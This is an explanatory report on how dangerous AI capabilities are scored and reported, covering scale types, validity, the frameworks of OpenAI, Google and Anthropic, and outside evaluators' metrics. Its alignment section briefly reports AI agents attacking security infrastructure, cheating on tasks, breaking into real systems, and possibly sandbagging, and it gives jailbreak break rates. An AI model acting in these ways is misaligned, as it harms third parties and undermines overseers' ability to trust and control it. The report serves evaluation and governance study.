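# Coarse and fine-grained scoring in high-stakes judgments of AI capability

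## What does a capability score measure, and what kinds of score are there?

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could enable severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or automating AI research. Companies that build the most advanced models test for such capabilities before release, and government institutes and outside specialists run their own tests. Each test produces a long record of what the model did, but the people who decide on release, and later the public, mostly see a much shorter result: a yes or no, a level on a scale, a number, or a phrase such as "low risk". These forms carry different amounts of information and rest on different assumptions, so a reader who mistakes one for another can easily draw a conclusion the test doesn't support.

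### From test result to action

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator gives a model 20 cyberattack tasks. In each, the model must find a weakness in a practice network and copy a hidden file. The raw results are 20 logs of commands, and in 13 of them the model gets the file. The evaluator turns the logs into a score of 65%. Before the test, the developer had announced that solving 12 tasks would count as reaching its capability threshold, the point at which it must add new safeguards. The verdict is therefore "above the threshold", and the action is to offer the model only to vetted customers and monitor how they use it.

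Somebody made a choice at every step: to give no credit for a half-finished attack, to count all 20 tasks equally, to set the threshold at 12 rather than 15, and to judge vetting customers a sufficient response.

Real procedures follow the same stages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body, describes structured tests followed by analysis that includes expert judgment. Developers then ask whether the model has any of the capabilities they named in advance as intolerable without safeguards. Some company frameworks specify a set of safeguards for each such capability, while others call for a new risk assessment once the safeguards are in place. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, sets out a similar procedure. Signatories evaluate the model, estimate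 the probability and severity of harm, and compare the model with risk tiers they have defined in terms of capability. They must leave a safety margin, partly because tests may miss some of what the model can do. If they judge the risk unacceptable, they restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI tests, that a figure like the 65% is an inference, not a direct measurement. Anyone who reports a plain average has in effect adopted classical test theory, in which an observed score equals a true score plus random error and every question is equally informative. Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams, estimates ability from which questions a candidate gets right, given how hard each one is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Two models that both solve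 13 tasks can therefore receive different ability estimates.

Jo and Wilson tried both theories on seven open-source models. One model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its estimated ability was lower on the sarcasm task, whose questions were easier. Jo and Wilson also doubt that a model's errors are random, since performance shifts systematically with the phrasing of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding context. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) calls the raw benchmark score an "instrument indication" and the capability inferred from it the "measurement outcome".

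### Types of scale

The usual vocabulary for kinds of score comes from psychology. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness, and its 19 members never agreed. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement. Each kind depends on what one can establish about the things being measured: that two are equal, that one is greater, that two differences are equal, or that two ratios are equal.

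A nominal scale shows only whether things are the same or different. If the evaluator codes the tasks as 1 for guessing passwords and 2 for exploiting software flaws, the numbers are labels. She can count the tasks under each label and find the most common type, and she could swap the labels without losing information. An ordinal scale adds order, as when minerals are ranked by hardness. Levels 1 to 5 could be renumbered 1, 2, 10, 50 and 51, because only the ranking carries information. An interval scale has equal steps, so subtraction makes sense, but its zero is a convention. The gap between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius equals the gap between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, elapsed time or a simple count, has both equal steps and a true zero.

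Stevens tests each of the four scales by asking which changes to its numbers leave it as good as before. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates this with inches and centimetres, which are equally legitimate ways to record a length. A conclusion about length should therefore hold in both units.

A simpler set of three terms covers most AI evaluation. Categorical scores are Stevens's nominal scores, and include yes or no. Ordinal scores are ordered levels with no fixed distance between them. Continuous scores are numbers with meaningful distances between them, and include interval and ratio scales and, loosely, counts, which move in whole steps. One can count categorical scores, count and rank ordinal ones, and count, rank and subtract continuous ones. In Perrier's examples, a model's architecture type is nominal and its place on a leaderboard is ordinal. Training time is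 on a ratio scale, and an ability estimate from item response theory would be on an interval scale.

Suppose the developer in the invented case uses a scale of five levels. Up to 5 solved tasks is level 1, 6 to 11 is level 2, 12 to 14 is level 3, 15 to 17 is level 4, and 18 or more is level 5. Level 3 is also called "High", and the threshold is its lower edge, 12 solved tasks. The same 20 logs then support five true reports.

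| Report | Kind of score | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | Count | Subtract and take ratios of solved tasks; see how large the test was |
| 65% | Proportion, with limits at 0 and 100 | Subtract from another model's percentage on the same tasks; the size of the test is gone |
| Level 3 of 5 | Ordinal | Rank models; a step from 2 to 3 need not equal a step from 3 to 4 |
| High | Ordinal for a reader who knows the full list of words, otherwise a label | Rank models, given the list |
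| Above the threshold | Categorical (two classes) | Sort models into two groups and count them |

Anyone with the developer's rules can work down this table from the count. Nobody can work back up.

Statisticians have argued about Stevens's typology ever since, mostly about whether it should dictate which calculations are allowed. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that the type of scale is not a fixed property of the data. In their example, guests at a reception received numbered tickets in order of arrival, and the winning raffle number was 126. One guest used the number as a label when she compared it with her own ticket, then as a count when she remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. One author, who held ticket 56, used it as a rank when he concluded that he had arrived too early to win. They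 add that percentages fit none of Stevens's types well, because they have a floor and a ceiling and so cannot shift freely in either direction.

The objection applies to "13 of 20". The figure is on a ratio scale when it counts solved tasks, since a model that solves 14 has solved twice as many as one that solves 7. When it is used to measure hacking skill, it may support only a ranking, because the step from 7 to 8 may not take as much skill as the step from 13 to 14. Perrier notes that even a single ranking may not exist when one system is better at some tasks and worse at others. Velleman and Wilkinson still find the typology useful for checking a conclusion, because an analyst can ask what type of scale the conclusion needs and whether the data could plausibly supply one. That seems the right way to use it for capability scores too.

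### Capability, propensity and risk

A capability is what a system can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a propensity as what the system tends to do. Most alignment evaluations, which examine whether a system behaves as people intend, measure propensities, such as how readily it deceives or resists correction. Risk is the probability and severity of harm in the world. It depends on capability and propensity together, and on much outside the model. The European Commission's chapter lists possible sources of risk such as a model's access to tools, its number of users, how easily its guardrails can be removed, and the vulnerability of whatever it might affect.

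The two kinds of trait also have different mathematical shapes. In the standard model of a capability, the chance of success on a task is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$. Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the task's difficulty, $a$ the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Their example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The middle option is worth the most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5). A reckless system will go for the 500 and an overcautious one will take the sure 10. They therefore multiply two S-curves,

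$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - l))\,\sigma(a(u - \theta)),$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the propensity, $l$ and $u$ mark the lower and upper ends of the acceptable band, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. If $u$ goes to infinity, so that there is no such thing as too much, the formula turns back into the capability model. In their experiments, capability and propensity together predicted a model's performance better than either did alone. A ladder with a single threshold at the top suits a trait where more is always more. It can suit a propensity badly, because both ends of the scale may be dangerous.

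People often read a score for one of these three things as a score for another. Suppose that in 4 of its 7 failures, the model refused to attack the network. It then solved 13 of the 16 tasks it attempted, or 81%, so the 65% reflects both its ability and its willingness, and a determined user might well overcome its refusals. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to check whether a low score comes from refusals or from "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. Evaluators try to close the gap through capability elicitation, which means using better prompts, more computing time, extra tools or further training to get a system's best performance in a test. If they have done little of this, a low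 score is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

People mistake capability for risk at least as often. A model rated "High" for cyberattack capability may pose little risk if access to it is strictly controlled, while a weaker model that anyone can download and modify may pose more.

### Reliability, validity and calibration

A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same answer. When judges do the scoring, the relevant kind of reliability is inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different judges of the same material agree beyond what chance would produce. Two graders who pass nearly everything will nearly always agree, so their agreement is little evidence of good judgment. In the invented case, one grader might give credit for a run in which the model broke in but copied the wrong file, while another might not, so the count would be 14 or 13 depending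 on the grader. Romero and colleagues give a real example of imperfect agreement, though their figures are not corrected for chance. One AI model wrote test items, each aimed at a particular range on a seven-step scale from −3 to +3, and a second model judged each item's range without seeing the target. Across 8,374 items, both ends of the judged range matched the target exactly for 30.5% and came within one step for 83.2%.

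A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and even a perfectly reliable test can be invalid. If the 20 practice networks have no defenders watching for intruders, every grader could agree on a score of 13 and the score would still be a poor guide to attacks on a real company. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the general point that evaluators want a reliable estimate of capability, and that a reliable benchmark is only a means to it.

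*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or no definition at all. Slightly under half came with no reported argument or evidence for their validity. A test can also be invalid because it leaves out part of the subject. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers test for some of these capabilities privately, but public benchmark scores don't show whether a model has them.

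Calibration applies only to stated probabilities. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to each of 50 events is well calibrated if about 5 of them happen. Calibration doesn't apply to the 65% in the example, which is the share of tasks solved, not the chance of a successful attack. If an expert looks at the same results and puts the chance of a serious AI-assisted break-in within a year at 5%, that is a forecast, and calibration is the right standard for it. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check such forecasts against a long run of outcomes, so readers have to judge the expert by their record on more ordinary questions.

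### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Two experts may both put that chance at 5%, one after spending six months watching people attempt attacks with the model's help and the other after reading a table of benchmark results. Their likelihood estimates are the same, but their analytic confidence, meaning the quality of the evidence behind the number, is very different. In practice, one new finding would change their estimates by different amounts. An error bar on the 65% conveys a little of this difference in confidence, since it reflects how few tasks there were, but it doesn't show whether they were the right tasks.

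Many formats have room for either the likelihood of a risk or the strength of the evidence, but not both. The European Commission's examples of risk estimates include a matrix with the entries "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", but none of the examples includes the strength of the evidence. The chapter deals with uncertainty separately, through the safety margin. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) comes closer, with a table that rates evidence and severity separately for each risk, although severity differs from likelihood. Unless likelihood and evidence are separated, "low risk" can mean either that thorough testing found little danger or that little testing has been done.

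### Unequal costs and distant readers

These distinctions would matter less if mistakes were cheap, or equally expensive in both directions. Missing a dangerous model could contribute to mass casualties. Restricting a harmless one costs revenue and delays useful work. Let $M$ be the cost of a miss, $R$ the cost of a needless restriction and $p$ the probability that the model is dangerous. Release has an expected cost of $pM$ and restriction one of $(1-p)R$, so restriction is the cheaper course whenever $p$ exceeds $R/(R+M)$. If a miss is 99 times as costly, that point is 1%. (The sum is crude. It assumes that restriction works and that someone can put a figure on $M$.)

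Restriction also has downsides. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Several companies faced a version of this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. A yes-or-no format can't express that uncertainty, which was enough to justify action because underestimating the danger would do far more harm than overestimating it.

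Most people who rely on a verdict never see the logs. Under the European Commission's chapter, regulators receive a detailed report, while the public gets at most a high-level summary of the results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that the lack of results for individual test questions worsens existing validity problems. In the invented case, a hospital's security chief who reads "above the threshold" cannot tell whether the model solved 12 tasks or 20, or whether any of them resembled a hospital network. The developer set the threshold at 12 based on its own costs, which may be quite different from the hospital's.

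## What do AI developers and evaluators report today?

The threshold in the invented case was a count, 12 tasks out of 20, but real thresholds rarely take that form. A developer's safety framework, the document that sets out its capability thresholds and planned responses, usually describes in a sentence or two what a dangerous model could do. The company's staff then judge whether the test results meet that description. Numbers appear mostly in the test results and in the work of outside evaluators, where they seldom come with a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a framework. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which make the strongest public models, have each structured theirs differently.

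### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. According to Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models*, High in cybersecurity means that a model could produce working exploits for zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) or assist stealthy intrusions into companies. After scores on its internal hacking puzzles rose from 27% to 76% in three months of 2025, OpenAI warned that its models might reach this level, which is defined in words rather than by a score.

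OpenAI also defines the Critical level with a description. Under *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits, of every severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be.

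GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive this rating. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities. By September 1 it had concluded that the model met the threshold. It released Astra two days later and explained the rating in plain language in its *Safety overview* (2026): given the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems.

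The evidence included both benchmark scores and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to write exploits for known flaws. Because some of those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process. In the expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host machine. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from ordinary user access to full control.

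The expert work is probably the most important evidence here. A perfect benchmark score shows that the model can answer the hardest questions on the test, but not how far its ability exceeds them. The browser and operating-system attacks match the wording of the threshold much more closely, though readers still have to rely on OpenAI's claim that they amount to "many" critical systems.

A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it tested protections. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and at first limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of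 testers.

### Google's Critical Capability Levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, identifies ways a model could cause severe harm. For each, it defines a Critical Capability Level, the minimum capability a model would need to cause that harm. A model reaches the cyber level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm can in principle be calculated by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its severity and adding the results, but Google gives no figure for it.

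Google's five critical levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the acceleration of AI research, and its full automation. None has a numerical cutoff. All five have "level 1" in their names, but none has a level 2, so each is in effect a yes-or-no question. In April 2026 Google added a lower step, the Tracked Capability Level, for significant but not severe harm. It has defined only two so far, one for weapons of mass destruction and one for a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight. A model reaches the oversight level when Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Doubt is therefore enough for a model to reach this level, whereas OpenAI's "cannot rule out" in August was an interim finding.

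A model reaches Google's level for accelerating research when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. No test of the model alone could show whether this has happened, and Google plans to look at its own rate of progress as well as at evaluations.

Google runs early warning evaluations to avoid discovering a dangerous capability too late. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to be crossed before a model reaches a critical level. The thresholds may combine test results with expert opinion, and the framework gives no values for them. When a model crosses one, Google works out how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response, which can include moving the alert threshold. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance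 body must approve it before external release. Google also sets out a security level for each critical level, using a scale from the research organisation RAND that grades security rather than capability. The recommended levels are 2+ for the misuse levels, 3 for accelerating AI research and 4 for automating it.

Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. The frontierrisk newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but objects that it still depends on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

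### Anthropic's move from levels to arguments

Anthropic started with something closer to a scale of levels but has largely abandoned it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), early versions defined numbered AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. In 2024 the company separated capability thresholds from the levels, which then referred only to groups of safeguards. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and asked its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level in advance because, it said, thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Since the policy was rewritten in February 2026, the levels have described only the safeguards already in place.

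In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds. The one for known types of chemical and biological weapons is typical. It covers a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The footnotes to the threshold for new types of weapon give some figures, such as a team with millions of dollars and a pool of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists. Anthropic offers these as illustrations, so they aren't cutoffs. The threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes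 settings has no numbers.

The exception is automated research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of 5 of theirs, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Google's equivalent requires "approximately comparable" costs, without giving a number. The factor of 5 applies only to cost, so someone still has to judge whether the model could "fully substitute" for the staff, and the policy doesn't specify a test score that would establish this. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gives Anthropic's results on a test of substituting for its researchers: 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2. These results don't show how far each model is from the threshold.

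Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its system cards, which accompany each new model, focus on what the model can do and how it behaves. Anthropic presented the first Risk Report as going beyond system cards, and its policy calls for an assessment of how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together. The resulting rating is given in words. An earlier document of the same type argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 acting on its own in ways that lead to catastrophe was "very low but not negligible".

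Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its misalignment rating on eight numbered claims. The third is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims. Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely", experience with deliberately adversarial training makes it "somewhat unlikely", the training actually used is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it, and the alignment tests make it "unlikely". Anthropic rates none of the four as strongly as the conclusion, so the argument works only if the four lines of evidence are at least partly independent. The overall rating for misalignment was "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted.

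No rating in a Risk Report automatically triggers a particular safeguard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy, and the report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account.

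Outside reviews partly answer that objection. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its "very low" risk rating. METR reviewed the August version with access to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is a separate question from how high the risk is.

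Reviewers' access varies a good deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

### Time horizons, success rates and break rates

Outside evaluators mostly publish numbers. The best known is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually half. METR first collects tasks, mainly in software, and estimates how long each takes a person with the right skills. It then runs a model on all of them and records successes and failures. Models nearly always succeed on tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm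 of task length:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)),$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ the steepness of the fall and $h$ the time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. This is the standard capability curve from the previous section, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability.

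In an invented case, a model has a horizon of 8 hours and a $\beta$ of 1. The formula then makes the odds of success equal to $h/t$. On a 2-hour task they are 4 to 1, or 80%, and on a 32-hour task 1 to 4, or 20%. The model's horizon at 80% success is therefore only 2 hours. A second model with the same 8-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 2 would reach 80% at 4 hours. The usual headline figure can't distinguish these two models, although someone who needs dependable work would much prefer the second. (So would an attacker who gets only one try.)

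In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR put the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon measures task length, so it is on a ratio scale. None of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic thresholds described above refers to it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports how often a model succeeds and how much the attempt costs. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), both models took over a simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Because no completed run failed, this is also roughly its cost per success. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so its success rate is zero and it has no cost per success. Cost matters because an attack that works half the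 time for $168 is a different threat from one that works half the time for $100,000. The test conditions matter too, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute still took the result as support for OpenAI's Critical rating of both models.

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a "break rate", the chance that one attempt to get past a model's safeguards with prompts will succeed. In November 2026, the break rate for requests for help with biological weapons was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4% and 5.7%.

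A break rate doesn't measure capability, since a model with no knowledge of biology could break every time and still be of little use to a terrorist. The 2.9% figure also covers only a single attempt, while a determined user makes many, so it may understate the risk considerably. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts would be $1 - 0.971^{50}$, or about 77%. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failures and a well-defended model may resist a whole family of attacks, so the true probability could be higher or lower.

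### How evaluators report alignment

Alignment evaluations also produce rates, mostly for propensities, or what a model tends to do. After an incident in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test compromised another company's systems, OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from that test into traps where a model could work on its assigned problem or attack the security infrastructure around it. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the infrastructure in 56% of tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra in none. Both ran without their production safeguards, so neither figure describes normal use. Gray Swan reports how often an agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

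A rate counts every instance equally, whether the agent faked a test result or sabotaged a safety system. A judge model, which is an AI model that scores another model's behaviour, can take severity into account. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, one model simulates the users and environment of the model under test and tries to provoke bad behaviour. A judge model then reads the conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deception. Evaluators average the scores over many conversations. The scale is finer than a yes or no, but its steps reflect the judge's opinion, so it is only ordinal, meaning that equal differences in score need not reflect equal differences in behaviour.

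Developers report some findings in prose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic found three of them in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts. After the fourth turned up, it scanned roughly 481 million, had Claude examine 9.2 million of those more closely, and found nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million would be a misleading rate, because Anthropic deliberately searched broadly and most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. The useful part of the assessment is its account of what the models did. Anthropic judged that they had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide anything.

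System cards often reduce such material to a phrase. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described alignment risk as "low" while the body used "very low". On a scale with so few levels, one missing word changes the rating by a whole step. Numerical results also change if the test changes. Three weeks after launch, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the GPT-6 Astra system card explaining that it had updated some alignment evaluations, and put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix.

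Developers rarely publish thresholds for alignment results, and instead use the results as evidence for broader judgments. For instance, Google may accept a model that has reached its tracked level for evading oversight if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Google decides how low a rate of cheating or deception is enough to justify that judgment.

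### How measurable the thresholds are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, checked twelve company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wanted each company to state the most risk it would accept, as a probability and severity of harm, and then translate that limit into pairs of thresholds. When a measurable sign of danger passes the first threshold in a pair, a measure of the safeguards must reach the second. The invented rule of 12 tasks would supply the first threshold.

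Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk is tolerable. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to the use of words like "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition, whether quantitative or qualitative. Even a framework that combined the companies' best answers to every criterion would score only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes thresholds, compared with 75% on governance.

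The study scores what companies have written rather than what they do, and Stelling and colleagues concede that the scoring involves subjective judgment. It also predates the 2026 versions of the Google and Anthropic frameworks. However, Google's current document contains the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is the kind of wording the study criticises.

Experts don't agree that using more numbers is the solution. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports how far 166 specialists agreed with 98 statements in late 2024. Participants generally wanted thresholds that are justified, future-proof and explicit about uncertainty, and that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. They were also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but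 the summary of what they agreed on doesn't include this. They favoured several types of threshold for different purposes, such as triggering further scrutiny, requiring safeguards or pausing development. They were unsure how many tiers each type should have, and had no shared view on how to justify a specific threshold.

Most participants thought that a company should tell the public and key stakeholders when a model exceeds a threshold, but they disagreed about what else the company should do. Schuett and colleagues warn that they never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, so the survey may have led participants to assume that they are. Several participants raised doubts unprompted, because the methods for measuring capabilities and estimating risks are so weak.

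Current practice fits poorly with the wish for verifiable thresholds, because most of the results that are easiest for outsiders to check don't trigger any action.

| Who reports | What | Form | Number in the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyber capability, High or Critical | Ordered levels defined in words | None | At Critical, stronger safeguards during development and before release |
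| Google | Whether a model has reached a critical or tracked level | Yes or no in each area, defined in words | None | Risk review before release; at a critical level, also a safety case and a recommended security level |
| Anthropic, policy | Whether a model has crossed one of four thresholds | Yes or no, defined mostly in words | Only for automated research: costs within a factor of 5, or progress at twice the speed | Planned safeguards for each threshold; for automated research, also external review |
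| Anthropic, Risk Report | Overall risk | Words such as "low", with a written argument | No threshold | Executives decide whether to proceed |
| METR | Time horizon | Hours | No threshold | Nothing automatic |
| UK AI Security Institute | Success rate and cost of an attack | Percentage and dollars | No threshold | Nothing automatic; supported OpenAI's Critical rating |
| Gray Swan | Break rates and cheating rates | Percentages | No threshold | Nothing automatic |
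| Developers, from judge models | Deception and similar behaviour | Ratings from 1 to 10, often averaged | Usually none published | Evidence for system cards and release decisions |

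## What is lost when a measurement is reduced to a level?

The five levels in the invented case came from dividing a count of solved tasks into bands. An evaluator whose tasks vary in difficulty can instead base the levels on difficulty. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, describes one such method in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. The evaluator chooses a success rate in advance (Irregular's example is 10%) and prepares a separate set of tasks at each of several difficulties. She runs the model on every task several times and plots its success rate at each difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100%, drops through a middle zone and ends near zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses the chosen rate.

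Two invented models show what this leaves out.

| Task difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 95% | 60% | 12% | 0% |
| Model B | 100% | 100% | 95% | 80% | 5% |

If she reports whole levels and uses the 10% line, both models are at level 4, although B solves level-4 tasks nearly seven times as often. With a 50% line, A would drop to level 3 and B would stay at level 4. The low line suits a threat in which the attacker can easily retry, since even A would have about a 92% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. It is much less suitable when the attacker gets only one try. Irregular concedes that the method discards nuance but defends it as practical, because decisions often need a single number.

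METR's time horizon also comes from reading a curve at one point, with human working time as the measure of difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute does this for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reading a curve at one point can therefore give a fine-grained result if the evaluator has graded the tasks finely enough.

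Task difficulty can also be reduced to levels. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* (2026) rates simulated cyberattacks by how hard they would be for people, usually from 0 to 10, and divides that range into Easy, Medium, Hard and Expert. Irregular calls the scale subjective, though it has written reference descriptions for the scores and requires peer review. In its worked example, based on the methods of a Russian espionage group, the whole operation scores 5.4 (Medium), but the hardest step scores only 3.4 (Easy). The operation is harder than any one step because the attacker has to plan and connect ten of them. An attack with one moderately hard step could also be rated Medium, so Irregular publishes the score for each step beside the total.

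### The cost of a split

The crudest reduction splits scores into two classes. Suppose that hacking scores across many models follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and have a correlation of $r$ with the damage the models do in realistic trials. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, showed that replacing each score with "above the median" or "below the median" lowers the correlation to about $0.80r$.

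The factor is the correlation between the original score and its own two-class version. Put the scores in standard units, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and code the two classes as +1 and −1. The correlation between score and class is then the average distance of a score from the middle, which for a bell curve is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.798. Under Cohen's assumptions the class is related to the damage only through the score, so its correlation with the damage is 0.798 times $r$. For a cut at any point, the factor is

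$$e = \frac{h}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

where $p$ is the share of cases on one side of the cut and $h$ is the height of the standard bell curve there. At the median this is 0.399 divided by 0.5.

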